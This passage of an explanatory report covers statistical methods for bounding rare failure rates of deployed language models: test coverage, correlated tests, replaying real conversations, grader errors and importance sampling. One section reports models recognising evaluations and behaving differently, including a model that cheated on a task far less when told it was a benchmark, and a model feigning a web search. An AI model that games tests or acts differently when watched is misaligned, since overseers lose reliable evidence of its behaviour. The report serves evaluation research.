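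The simplest useful assumption is that no input is more than M times as common in real use as in the tests. The failure rate in real use is then at most M times the rate in the test population, because each term of the sum P(x) · q(x) grows by at most that factor. With M = 5, a bound of one in 10,000 on the test population becomes one in 2,000 for real use. But M is infinite if any input that occurs in real use could never occur in the tests.

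Kaur measured how closely two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries, by two measures of similarity. The benchmarks' designers intended this difference, since they were imitating misuse. The comparison shows that passing AdvBench can't replace a test on ordinary conversations, but Kaur points out that it doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks.

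### Whose use the tests represent

Even a perfect random sample of a service's traffic represents only the average user. Zhao argues that reliability belongs to a specified group of users, and the difference between groups depends on how much the model's performance varies across kinds of input. In the example given earlier, GPT-4o fails 13% or 41% of the time depending on the mix of two kinds of reading question. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues ran the same comparison on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered about 90% of one kind and 84% of the other correctly, so the same change of mix raises its failure rate only from about 11% to 15%. They chose these mixes as illustrations rather than measuring them from real users.

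A low overall failure rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. If a group accounts for a share w of all use, its failures add w times its own failure rate to the overall rate. An upper bound of u on the overall rate therefore limits the group's rate only to u/w. If the pharmacy has shown that fewer than one reply in 10,000 is dangerous, and 1% of its customers' messages are in Polish, nearly one in 100 of those messages could still get a dangerous reply. Showing a lower rate for Polish-speaking customers requires testing a separate sample of their messages.

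Users also word the same request differently. One customer types "What is the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen for an adult?" and another types "ibuprofen max adult??". Zhao therefore separates how often a request occurs from how often people express it in each form. A tester who samples requests by frequency but writes one tidy version of each misses the variation in wording. Automatically generated paraphrases help only if they keep the meaning and appear in the test about as often as customers would use them.

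Records of past use are the natural source for both distributions, but they are incomplete. Small groups seldom appear in them, privacy rules remove some conversations, and users report only some of the failures they see. When nobody can justify exact frequencies, Zhao suggests working with a range of plausible profiles. Testing each kind of request separately makes this easy. In the pharmacy example, a bound of one in 10,000 on dose questions gave an overall bound of two per million replies, because 2% of questions were about doses. If that share could be as high as 5%, the pharmacy can raise the overall bound to five per million without running new tests.

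### The untested share of use

Some real use may be unlike anything in the tests. Let q be the share of real use that falls outside them. The overall failure rate is then

p = (1 − q) · (failure rate on tested kinds of input) + q · (failure rate on untested kinds).

Testing can bound the first failure rate, say by b. The second could be anything up to 1, so the most that the tests can establish is

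p ≤ (1 − q) · b + q.

This bound cannot fall below q, however many tests the tester runs on the rest. The tester can therefore claim one failure in a million only if the untested share is below one in a million.

| Untested share of use | Bound after 3,000 clean tests | Bound after 3 million clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| 1 in a million | 0.10% | 0.0002% |

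Small conveniences in testing can leave 1% or more of real use untested. If the pharmacy's testing software handles only text, the tester may leave out messages that include a photo of a prescription. If one message in 50 includes a photo, the bound for the whole service stays above 2%.

To get below that figure, the tester needs some reason to believe that the model rarely fails on the omitted messages. With a target of one in a million and an untested share of 1%, the failure rate on the omitted messages would have to be below one in 10,000. Showing this by testing takes 30,000 tests on those messages with no failures. The pharmacy could instead block messages with photos, or limit its claim to messages without them.

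Measuring the untested share also takes many messages. If a tester inspects n randomly chosen real messages and finds none of an untested kind, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the untested share. Showing that the share is below one in a million would take three million messages, as many as the main test. It is simpler to use those messages as the tests. A random sample of all of a service's traffic is drawn from every part of its current use, although it can't include what customers will start asking next month.

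### Related tests

A tester without enough real inputs can multiply them by changing names, numbers or wording. The variants of one original, or *seed*, tend to pass or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of independent tests. Statisticians express the loss with the *design effect*. If each seed has m variants, and the outcomes of two variants of one seed have correlation r, then

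effective sample size = number of tests / (1 + (m − 1) · r).

A correlation of 0 means the variants are as informative as unrelated tests, and a correlation of 1 means they all pass or all fail. The formula restates Wang's result from the first section, with r as the share of total variance that lies between prompts.

With 1,000 seeds, 100 variants of each, and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 100,000 tests are as informative as about 1,980 independent tests. Ten variants per seed would give an effective sample size of 1,818, so the other 90,000 tests add only about 160. No number of variants could raise the effective sample size above 2,000, the number of seeds divided by the correlation.

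Published correlations vary widely. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter or agree with users, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, which reduced the effective sample size to about 1,716. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions built from each underlying rule. Questions built from the same rule had an average correlation of 0.896, so the full set was equivalent to about 130 independent questions. The margin of error on a model's score was 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if every question were treated as independent.

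*KinyaMed* (2026) describes an extreme case, a test set of 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. If a model passed every row and the tester counted each sentence as one test, the upper bound on the model's failure rate would be 28%.

Kaur warns that the design effect is an approximation for the variance of an average, and that putting the effective sample size into a zero-failure bound is only a rule of thumb. The example with 1,000 seeds shows how rough that rule can be. Suppose a few seeds are faulty and each of their variants fails half the time. A hundred variants would almost certainly expose a faulty seed, so if no test fails, at most about three seeds in 1,000 are faulty and the failure rate is at most 0.15%. If the chance of failure instead varies smoothly between seeds, following the beta distribution that Kaur recommends, the same correlation gives a bound of 0.058%. Both bounds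 are far above the 0.003% that 100,000 independent tests would support.

A test without failures also provides no information about how failures cluster, so the tester has to estimate r from another source, such as a weaker model or a more common kind of error. The cautious alternative is to count only the seeds, which gives a bound of 0.3% here.

Reports of test results often omit the details needed for any of these corrections. Kaur cites Anthropic's report that its Claude 2 model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts failed, not how many responses. Readers can therefore estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts fail, but they can't calculate the failure rate per response, which is what a user would experience.

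Real traffic can produce related tests too. Zhao notes that separate conversations may share a customer, an incident or a retrieved document. If the pharmacy's tester draws every message from one afternoon when the dosage database was out of date, thousands of conversations may fail for the same reason. Drawing one message from each of many customers over many weeks avoids most of this overlap.

### Replaying real conversations

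A developer that already runs a popular service has millions of real inputs, although they come from conversations with an older model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-step method for using these inputs to test a new model.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations, keeping everything that came before each message and deleting everything after it.
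2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Grade the replies for each known kind, and treat the share that fail as a forecast of the rate after release.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about using tools. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release, because they had improved the method in the meantime, but before looking at the real outcomes. They made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

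They compared this representative test with a fault-finding one, "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had previously made models misbehave and that OpenAI also uses in its safety reports. The comparison covered only 13 cases where the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5 times from one model to the next. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the replays were right for 84% of changes of that size.

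The results for non-violent crime show why the fault-finding set did worse. On Challenging Prompts in this category, GPT-5.4's rate of unsafe replies was 0.0%, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.2. Based on this result, an extrapolation from earlier models forecast 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies in real use. The actual rate was 11.4, close to the 12.0 forecast from the replayed conversations.

The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of model and category. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work, gives the typical error as a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and a forecaster who knew only which kinds were common would probably achieve a high correlation too.

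### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues had predicted that their method would beat the simplest forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The results did not support this (p = 0.66). The replays did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was no better. Many rates had hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favoured the simple forecast. The replays did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

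The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real service, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Running more replays would have reduced sampling error but not the errors caused by the test environment.

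The forecasts are estimates, and their usual margin of error covers only chance variation in sampling. A developer who wants an upper bound on the rate in real use also has to allow for imperfect replays, and one forecast so far was too low by a factor of 21.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour can also miss rare ones, so before examining the results, the team calculated the lowest rate at which they could expect to notice a new kind in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They assumed that the search would find any behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed a 5% risk of missing any of up to ten new kinds. This rate was 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000 conversations. A behaviour this rare would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The search found no new kinds. This result depends on the assumption that the search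 never misses a behaviour that appears ten times. The evidence for that assumption is that the search would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, which is close to the 3/n bound of about one in 233,000 for 700,000 clean tests. Williams and colleagues also consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including such a failure. They suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards, which works best when failures are concentrated on a few kinds of input. This doesn't help if a new feature creates failures that the old conversations could never trigger.

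The study also excluded business accounts, employees, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, use of OpenAI's API, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. If the excluded traffic made up even 1% of all use, no upper bound on the whole service's failure rate could fall below 1% without further evidence, by the argument about untested shares.

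Work by agents is harder to replay, because a new model may issue commands that the old one never did. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, the team instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. Another model then tried to pick out the real session from each pair. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had them, which is about what guessing would produce.

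Outsiders don't have a developer's private records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the study with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but WildChat still predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. An outside assessor could use it to spot large differences in common misbehaviour, but not to support a tight bound.

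### Models that recognise tests

Language models can often tell whether a conversation is a test. If a model behaves differently when it detects one, recognizable tests sample the wrong part of the input space. Real inputs that don't look like tests then fall into the untested share, which can be very large.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.38% of real conversations. In the worst case, the model's behaviour in tests it recognises is no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and conventional tests leave about 95% of real use unexamined. If the model passed 100,000 tests but could recognise 98.9% of them, only the other 1,100 would count as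 evidence about the rest of its use. Even if those 1,100 were a random sample of that use, they would support an upper bound of 0.27% on its failure rate there.

Other models have a similar ability. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 conversations, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each developer's family did best. The models were asked to make this judgement, and a model that can recognise tests when asked does not necessarily consider whether it is being tested while it works.

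Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for real traffic. But in that comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. Normally, the method has a new model read text written by an older one, and Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the text affects how much a conversation looks like a test. The effect remained after they regenerated the last nine messages with another model. They recommend using real conversations from the same family of models as the one under test.

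Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six acted safely less often in evaluations than in comparable real situations, so the evaluations overstated their failure rates. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured changed their success, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

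In a small experiment on newer models, one model cheated less when told that its task was part of a benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post that describes the work as very tentative, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task it could complete by cheating. With one added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. A tester who used only the labelled version would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating about fivefold.

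Anthropic's measurements suggest that awareness of being tested is affecting more of its models' decisions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures that Anthropic obtained by examining its models' internal workings. This awareness appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that these figures do not show whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Reading the model's written reasoning is not enough to find out, because the awareness is "not always verbalized", as Anthropic reported in June 2026. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being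 tested.

Since the effect can raise or lower the failure rate, no standard correction will convert the rate in tests into the rate in use. The tester has to measure the gap for each model and set of tests by comparing the test results with those from similar situations in real traffic. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track this gap. A model has no real traffic before its first release, so replayed conversations are the closest substitute.

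### One version, one configuration

A bound applies to the service as it was during the tests. Zhao lists what has to stay fixed: the model, its standing instructions, its sampling settings, the documents it can retrieve, its filters and the rules that decide which model receives a request. Changing any of these can change the probability of failure on a given input. Changing the users alters the operational profile instead, and changing the grader alters the measured rate even if the service stays the same.

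In OpenAI's data, the typical week-to-week variation in a category's misbehaviour rate under the same model was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from updates to the standing instructions and some from shifts in what people asked. Zhao therefore recommends that a reliability claim name the exact version tested, give a review date, and list the changes that would require new tests before then.

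## Deciding which outputs count as failures

Testers can easily generate millions of short replies, but people would need years to grade them, so other language models do most of the grading. The criteria these models apply often depend partly on judgement. Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and it replies that a few days is usually fine but she should ask her doctor. Two pharmacists could disagree about whether that reply is dangerous. Zhao adds that the people who judge the replies may have different standards from the people who use the service. Running more tests doesn't settle whose standard should apply.

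### Two kinds of grading error

A grader can pass a failure, or it can flag an acceptable output. Its *sensitivity*, s, is the share of true failures that it flags. Its *false alarm rate*, f, is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. If the true failure rate is p, then

flagged rate = p · s + (1 − p) · f.

The first term counts true failures and the second counts false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) takes this relationship from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is.

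With no false alarms, each test produces a flag with probability p · s. If n tests produce no flags, the zero-failure rule bounds p · s at 3/n, so

p ≤ 3 / (n · s).

A grader that catches half of all failures doubles the number of tests needed to establish a given bound on the failure rate. When running more tests is easy, a tester can use a mediocre grader, provided its sensitivity (the share of failures it catches) is known. If that sensitivity could be zero, no number of tests without a flagged failure can bound the failure rate.

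False alarms matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose p is one in a million and f is one in a thousand. A million replies then contain about one true failure and 1,000 false alarms, and a test of three million replies would produce about 3,000 flags even if the model never failed. A tester who knew s and f exactly could solve the equation for p:

p = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f).

But the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 55 from one such test to another, which would hide the three true failures. The tester would also have to measure f, and people would have to label about a billion acceptable replies to estimate it with a standard error of one in a million.

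### Reviewing the flagged outputs

People can read the flagged replies and discard the false alarms instead of subtracting them from the count. Reviewing 3,000 flagged replies at a minute each takes 50 hours, compared with 50,000 hours for all three million. If the reviewers find no true failures, the bound of 3/(n · s) applies. Here s describes the whole procedure, since a failure is counted only if the model flags it and the reviewer recognises it.

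The reviewers' workload depends on the false alarm rate. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested graders on a simulated customer-support desk, inserting one fault at a time into correct runs so that the right label was always known. One small model flagged 99% of the 300 faulty runs but also all 100 correct ones, so people would still have had to review almost every run.

A larger model, told to check each step, flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. With so few correct runs, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, three million tests would produce 108,000 false alarms, which would take 1,800 hours to review at one minute each.

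### Showing that a grader catches failures

To measure sensitivity, a tester gives the grader outputs that are known to be failures. If the grader catches all 60, its miss rate is at most 5% by the 3/n rule, so its sensitivity is at least 95%. Showing 99% sensitivity takes 300 known failures, all caught. This bound has a 5% risk of being wrong, in addition to the risk in the main test. If the tester splits a total risk of 5% equally between the two, 60 known failures support a sensitivity of only 94%, and the bound on the failure rate becomes 3.9/n instead of 3/n.

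Collecting the 60 failures is harder than grading them. At a failure rate of one in a million, testers would need about 60 million replies to find that many, even with a perfect grader. They therefore use failures from red-teaming or weaker models, or write their own. The measured sensitivity then applies only to failures of those kinds. If the pharmacy's 60 examples are all overdoses of common painkillers, they give little evidence that the grader would notice a dangerous combination of two drugs.

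This method is weakest on new kinds of failure. If the grader catches every painkiller overdose but misses every dangerous combination, a test that finds no failures bounds the rate of overdoses but not the rate of dangerous combinations, however many replies it includes. An average score can hide such a gap. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) describes three leading models that graded the severity of agents' actions. Each gave exactly the right grade more than 85% of the time, but whenever a later step escalated an earlier harmful action, all three graded the case two levels too low.

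People can find new kinds of failure by auditing a random sample of the passed replies, but only common kinds. If they read m passed replies and find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate among passed replies is 3/m, so the sample size limits what they can establish, just as it does in the original test.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how the effort of labelling outputs shapes research. People labelled 6,642 outputs from models under attack, all of which an automatic grader had flagged as harmful. Only 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful, so false alarms can greatly exaggerate an attack's success. The researchers didn't label the outputs the grader had passed because doing so would have been "prohibitively inefficient", so the study can't show how many harmful outputs the grader missed.

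Four other graders in the same study, mostly older and smaller models, did little better than chance on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless outputs. For some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously but were wrong, which illustrates Zhao's warning that agreement between graders can't reveal a bias they share.

### Measured errors of model graders

Many studies report only how often a grader agrees with people. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a study of hate speech, for example, a model and human annotators gave the same label to 87.6% of 900 outputs. Agreement is a poor measure of a grader when failures are rare. If one output in a million is a failure, a grader that passes every output agrees with a perfect judge 99.9999% of the time.

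Studies that report false alarms and misses separately give very different results. *SARSteer* (2025) compares a model's safety labels with human labels on 500 outputs and finds far more false alarms than misses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, but this is 26 misses divided by all 270 responses. Dividing by only the roughly 195 responses that the experts considered unsafe gives a rate of about 13%.

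For agents, which runs are counted as failures depends heavily on what the grader can see. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted 416 errors, such as tenfold doses and skipped laboratory checks, into correct runs of agents working with medical records. Six models graded the faulty and correct versions separately. When they saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. When they also saw the agent's actions and the record system's responses, they flagged only 6% to 8% of the correct runs. They still missed 3% to 8% of the most dangerous errors, though there were only 12 of these. Only the model with special medical training missed potentially dangerous overdoses.

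A model used as a judge can miss failures even when it has full information. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, gave a model complete transcripts of agents' work and the code for the checks that defined a safety violation. It missed 12 of the 27 violations that those checks had found. With the server logs added, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms.

| Study | Failures missed | Acceptable outputs flagged |
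|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer*, safety of replies | 3 of 186 (1.6%) | 43 of 314 (14%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, safety of replies | about 13% | about 13% |
| Mohammadi, larger model checking each step | 43 of 300 (14%) | 0 of 100 |
| Ghafouri, most dangerous errors, grader sees actions and responses | 3% to 8% | 6% to 8% |
| Ye and colleagues, agents' safety violations | 12 of 27 (44%) | not given |

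If the grader's true sensitivity is 15 in 27, a tester needs 1.8 times as many clean tests. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 38%, which would raise the factor to 2.6. That many tests is practical for short queries. But the 12 repeated misses suggest that the grader consistently fails to detect some kinds of violation, and extra tests don't help with violations it never catches.

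A tester also cannot assume that a grader's errors will mostly be false alarms. In *SARSteer*, false alarms outnumbered misses by 14 to one, but *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests how models grade compliance with human rights, found roughly the opposite ratio for one grader.

The way a company uses a grader can also lower its effective sensitivity. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic pass-or-fail check failed none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The grading model had often detected such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or order confirmation. It filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no suitable category, and the pass-or-fail check didn't use its scores anyway.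 The tests deliberately included many difficult conversations, so the number of defects doesn't show how often customers would encounter them.

Human labels contain errors too. When two people independently reviewed 80 of the agent's conversations, one flagged 15 and the other nine. They disagreed on eight, and seven of those contained a real defect that one reviewer had missed. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), reviewers re-examined 25 apparent false alarms by model graders and found that 22 were real errors of a kind the reference labels didn't cover. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that sensitivity measured against imperfect labels describes agreement with the labellers rather than with the truth.

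### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) developed a four-step test that combines a small set of human labels with a large set of model labels.

1. People label a small random sample of outputs, and the grader labels the same sample. Comparing the labels gives estimates of s and f.
2. The grader labels a much larger sample from the same population.
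3. The tester converts the target failure rate, α, into the flagged rate that a model exactly at the target would produce: a = f + (s − f) · α.
4. The tester lowers this threshold to allow for chance, and accepts the model only if its flagged rate is below the result.

For 95% confidence, the lowered threshold is

a − 1.645 · √[a(1 − a)/N + α² · s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − α)² · f(1 − f)/m₀],

where N is the number of outputs that only the grader labels, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable outputs in the human-labelled sample.

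In their main simulation, Feng and colleagues used a target failure rate of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 model labels. Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures and flags 10% of acceptable outputs, and the human sample contains 20 failures. The grader would then flag 30% of outputs from a model exactly at the target, and the allowance for chance lowers the passing threshold to about 25%. Only about 2% of the variance in the formula comes from the 10,000 model labels and the rest comes from uncertainty about the grader, so adding a million more model labels would hardly help.

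The alternative is to use the 100 human labels alone. For large samples, Feng and colleagues prove that their method is more likely to accept a good model only if

(s − f)² > [α² · s(1 − s)/p + (1 − α)² · f(1 − f)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)].

With a true failure rate of 20%, the grader in the example narrowly meets the condition, since the left side is 0.64 and the right side is 0.57. For a grader that catches 80% of failures and flags 20% of acceptable outputs, the left side is 0.36 and the right side is 1.02, so the tester would do better to ignore that grader's 10,000 labels.

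For rare failures, the condition requires a false alarm rate below the failure rate. To support a claim of one failure in a million outputs, the grader would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a million acceptable outputs. People would also have to label millions of outputs for the human sample to contain some failures. With false alarm rates of 6% to 14%, as in much of the table, the method helps only when failures are at least about that common. For rarer failures, reviewing the flagged outputs is better.

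The method assumes that the human labels are correct and that the grader makes errors at the same rates in both samples. It also uses an approximation that Feng and colleagues say may lose accuracy when failures are rare or the human sample is very small. For example, if the grader makes no mistakes on the human-labelled sample, the last two terms under the square root are zero and the formula treats the grader as perfect. But a grader that makes no mistakes on 20 failures could still miss 14% of failures overall. Feng and colleagues suggest exact binomial bounds for such cases.

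Reusing one model's human labels for another model is risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same grader mark biology answers from two models, and s − f was 0.38 for one and 0.09 for the other. Because the correction divides by s − f, a small mismatch can cause a large error. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, sharing labels between models made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. A developer who releases a new version therefore needs new human labels to check the grader.

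### Tasks with exact checks

Some tasks hardly need a grader's judgement. In the study by Kim and colleagues, each math problem had a known answer, so software could check millions of outputs. Code can be checked the same way if the claim is only that it passes a fixed set of tests. In such cases, s is close to 1 and f is close to 0, so the 3/n bound applies almost unchanged.

Exact checks can also handle part of a broader task. Ye and colleagues wrote 125 rules forbidding certain actions and automatically checked what the agents did against them. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits they are given, applies a mechanical check first and uses a model to grade only the remaining runs. The model can add violations but can't remove one that the mechanical check found.

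An exact check finds only the faults its author thought to include. The original rule-based grader in Ghafouri's study passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. Mohammadi's rules caught every fault of four kinds but missed every fault of two other kinds. An extra rule about the order of steps caught all 50 faults of one of the missed kinds, but it also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that the original rules had passed.

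The pharmacy can use exact checks if it narrows its claim. If its chatbot has to enter every recommended dose in a separate field, a program can compare each one with the maximum in the pharmacy's drug reference. Three million tests without a dose above the listed maximum would then support a claim that fewer than one reply in a million recommends such a dose. The claim would not cover doses that are within the limit but dangerous for a customer with kidney disease.

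## Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Even with a perfect grader, rare failures are hard to measure because tests find so few of them. If a model fails once in 100,000 uses, a test of 100,000 representative inputs will find one failure on average, and 37% of the time it will find none. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make failures more common in the tests and correct for this afterwards. These methods can make an estimate far more precise for the same number of tests, but they help much less with an upper bound, which has to allow for failures the tests didn't find.

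### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* means testing failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of the pharmacy's messages ask about children's doses, and its chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 of them. Suppose, for now, that it never fails on any other message. Its overall failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The tester can run 100,000 tests and doesn't know the failure rate, but suspects that children's doses are a weak point.

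1. The tester spends 50,000 tests on children's doses and 50,000 on other messages, drawing at random within each kind.
2. Each test gets a weight, which is its kind's share of real use divided by its share of the tests. The weight is 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 for children's doses and 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 for other messages.
3. The tester runs the tests and adds up the weights of the failures. On average there are 50 failures, all on children's doses, with a total weight of 50 × 0.02 = 1.
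4. Dividing by the number of tests gives the estimate, 1 / 100,000.

The estimate is correct on average and is based on about 50 failures instead of one. Its standard error is about 14% of its value. Representative testing would need five million tests, 50 times as many, to be as precise.

The same calculation works for any choice of test inputs. If T(x) is the probability of input x in the tests, then the failure rate is

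p = Σ T(x) · [P(x) / T(x)] · q(x),

because T(x) cancels. The ratio P(x) / T(x) is the weight. The only condition is that every input that can fail must have some chance of appearing in the tests. For a conventional program, the ideal T would contain only failing inputs, in proportion to how often they occur in use. Every test would then fail with a weight of exactly p, and a single test would reveal the failure rate. Building that distribution requires knowing all the failures already, so practical methods try to approximate it.

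The weights also depend on the operational profile. If children's doses were really 2% of messages, the true failure rate would be two in 100,000, but a tester who believed the 1% figure would estimate one in 100,000, and running more tests would not reveal the mistake.

### Arithmetic problems with a few bad numbers

In the pharmacy example, the tester guessed where the failures were. Kim and colleagues used a program to find failures in their nine math word problems. They knew the profile exactly because they had made every version of a problem equally likely. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

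The failures were highly concentrated in versions with particular values. A problem about juggling balls contains a fraction that can take 31 values, and 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction was 2/7. Those versions, 3% of the total, therefore had a failure rate about 25 times the average. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of the Qwen model's failures came from versions in which the water part of the ratio was 1, which often led the model to convert cups into teaspoons when it shouldn't have. For Gemini, 81% of the failures on a problem about harvesting fruit came from versions in which the field's area was 35.

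To find such values, Kim and colleagues used the *cross-entropy method*, a technique for estimating rare events that dates from the 1990s.

1. Start with the original distribution, in which every value of every name and number is equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of versions, run the model and keep the failures. If there are none, leave the distribution unchanged and draw another batch.
3. Calculate each value's share of the failures, weighting each failure by P(x) / T(x) so that earlier changes to the distribution don't distort the count.
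4. Move the probability of each value a tenth of the way towards that share.
5. Repeat until ten batches are complete.
6. Mix the result with the original distribution, so that 10%, 30% or 50% of the final tests still come from the original.

If every batch contained enough failures, ten rounds would raise the share of juggling tests with the fraction 2/7 from 3% to about 55%. The mixing in the last step limits the weights. When 10% of the tests come from the original distribution, T(x) is at least a tenth of P(x), so no weight can exceed 10.

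Kim and colleagues measured the saving as the number of ordinary tests divided by the number of targeted tests needed for an equally narrow 99% interval. The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on the fruit problem with a majority vote among 16 answers. With four answers, the saving on the same problem was only 1.06-fold. Majority voting, which can also serve as a safeguard, removes scattered errors and leaves the ones the model makes repeatedly, which are easier to target. Across the 17 model-problem pairs with results at the largest number of votes, the median saving was about 4.6-fold with 10% mixing, and five pairs exceeded tenfold.

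A tester with a new model should expect somewhat smaller savings. Kim and colleagues took each saving from the best combination of batch size and test size among those whose intervals they had checked against a reference value. A tester who doesn't know the failure rate has no reference value and can't choose the combination this way. Kim and colleagues also expect the method to help less when errors are spread out, or when a single answer decides the result.

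### The cost of the first failure

The cross-entropy method can't guide sampling until it finds a failure. Kim and colleagues left out nine of their 27 model-problem pairs because the model made no errors on about 100,000 versions of the problem. For pairs without failures, they gave 5.3 in a million as the upper limit on the failure rate, using the ordinary formula for a million tests with no errors. Those tests reused stored answers to about 100,000 versions, so they provide less evidence than a million fresh tests.

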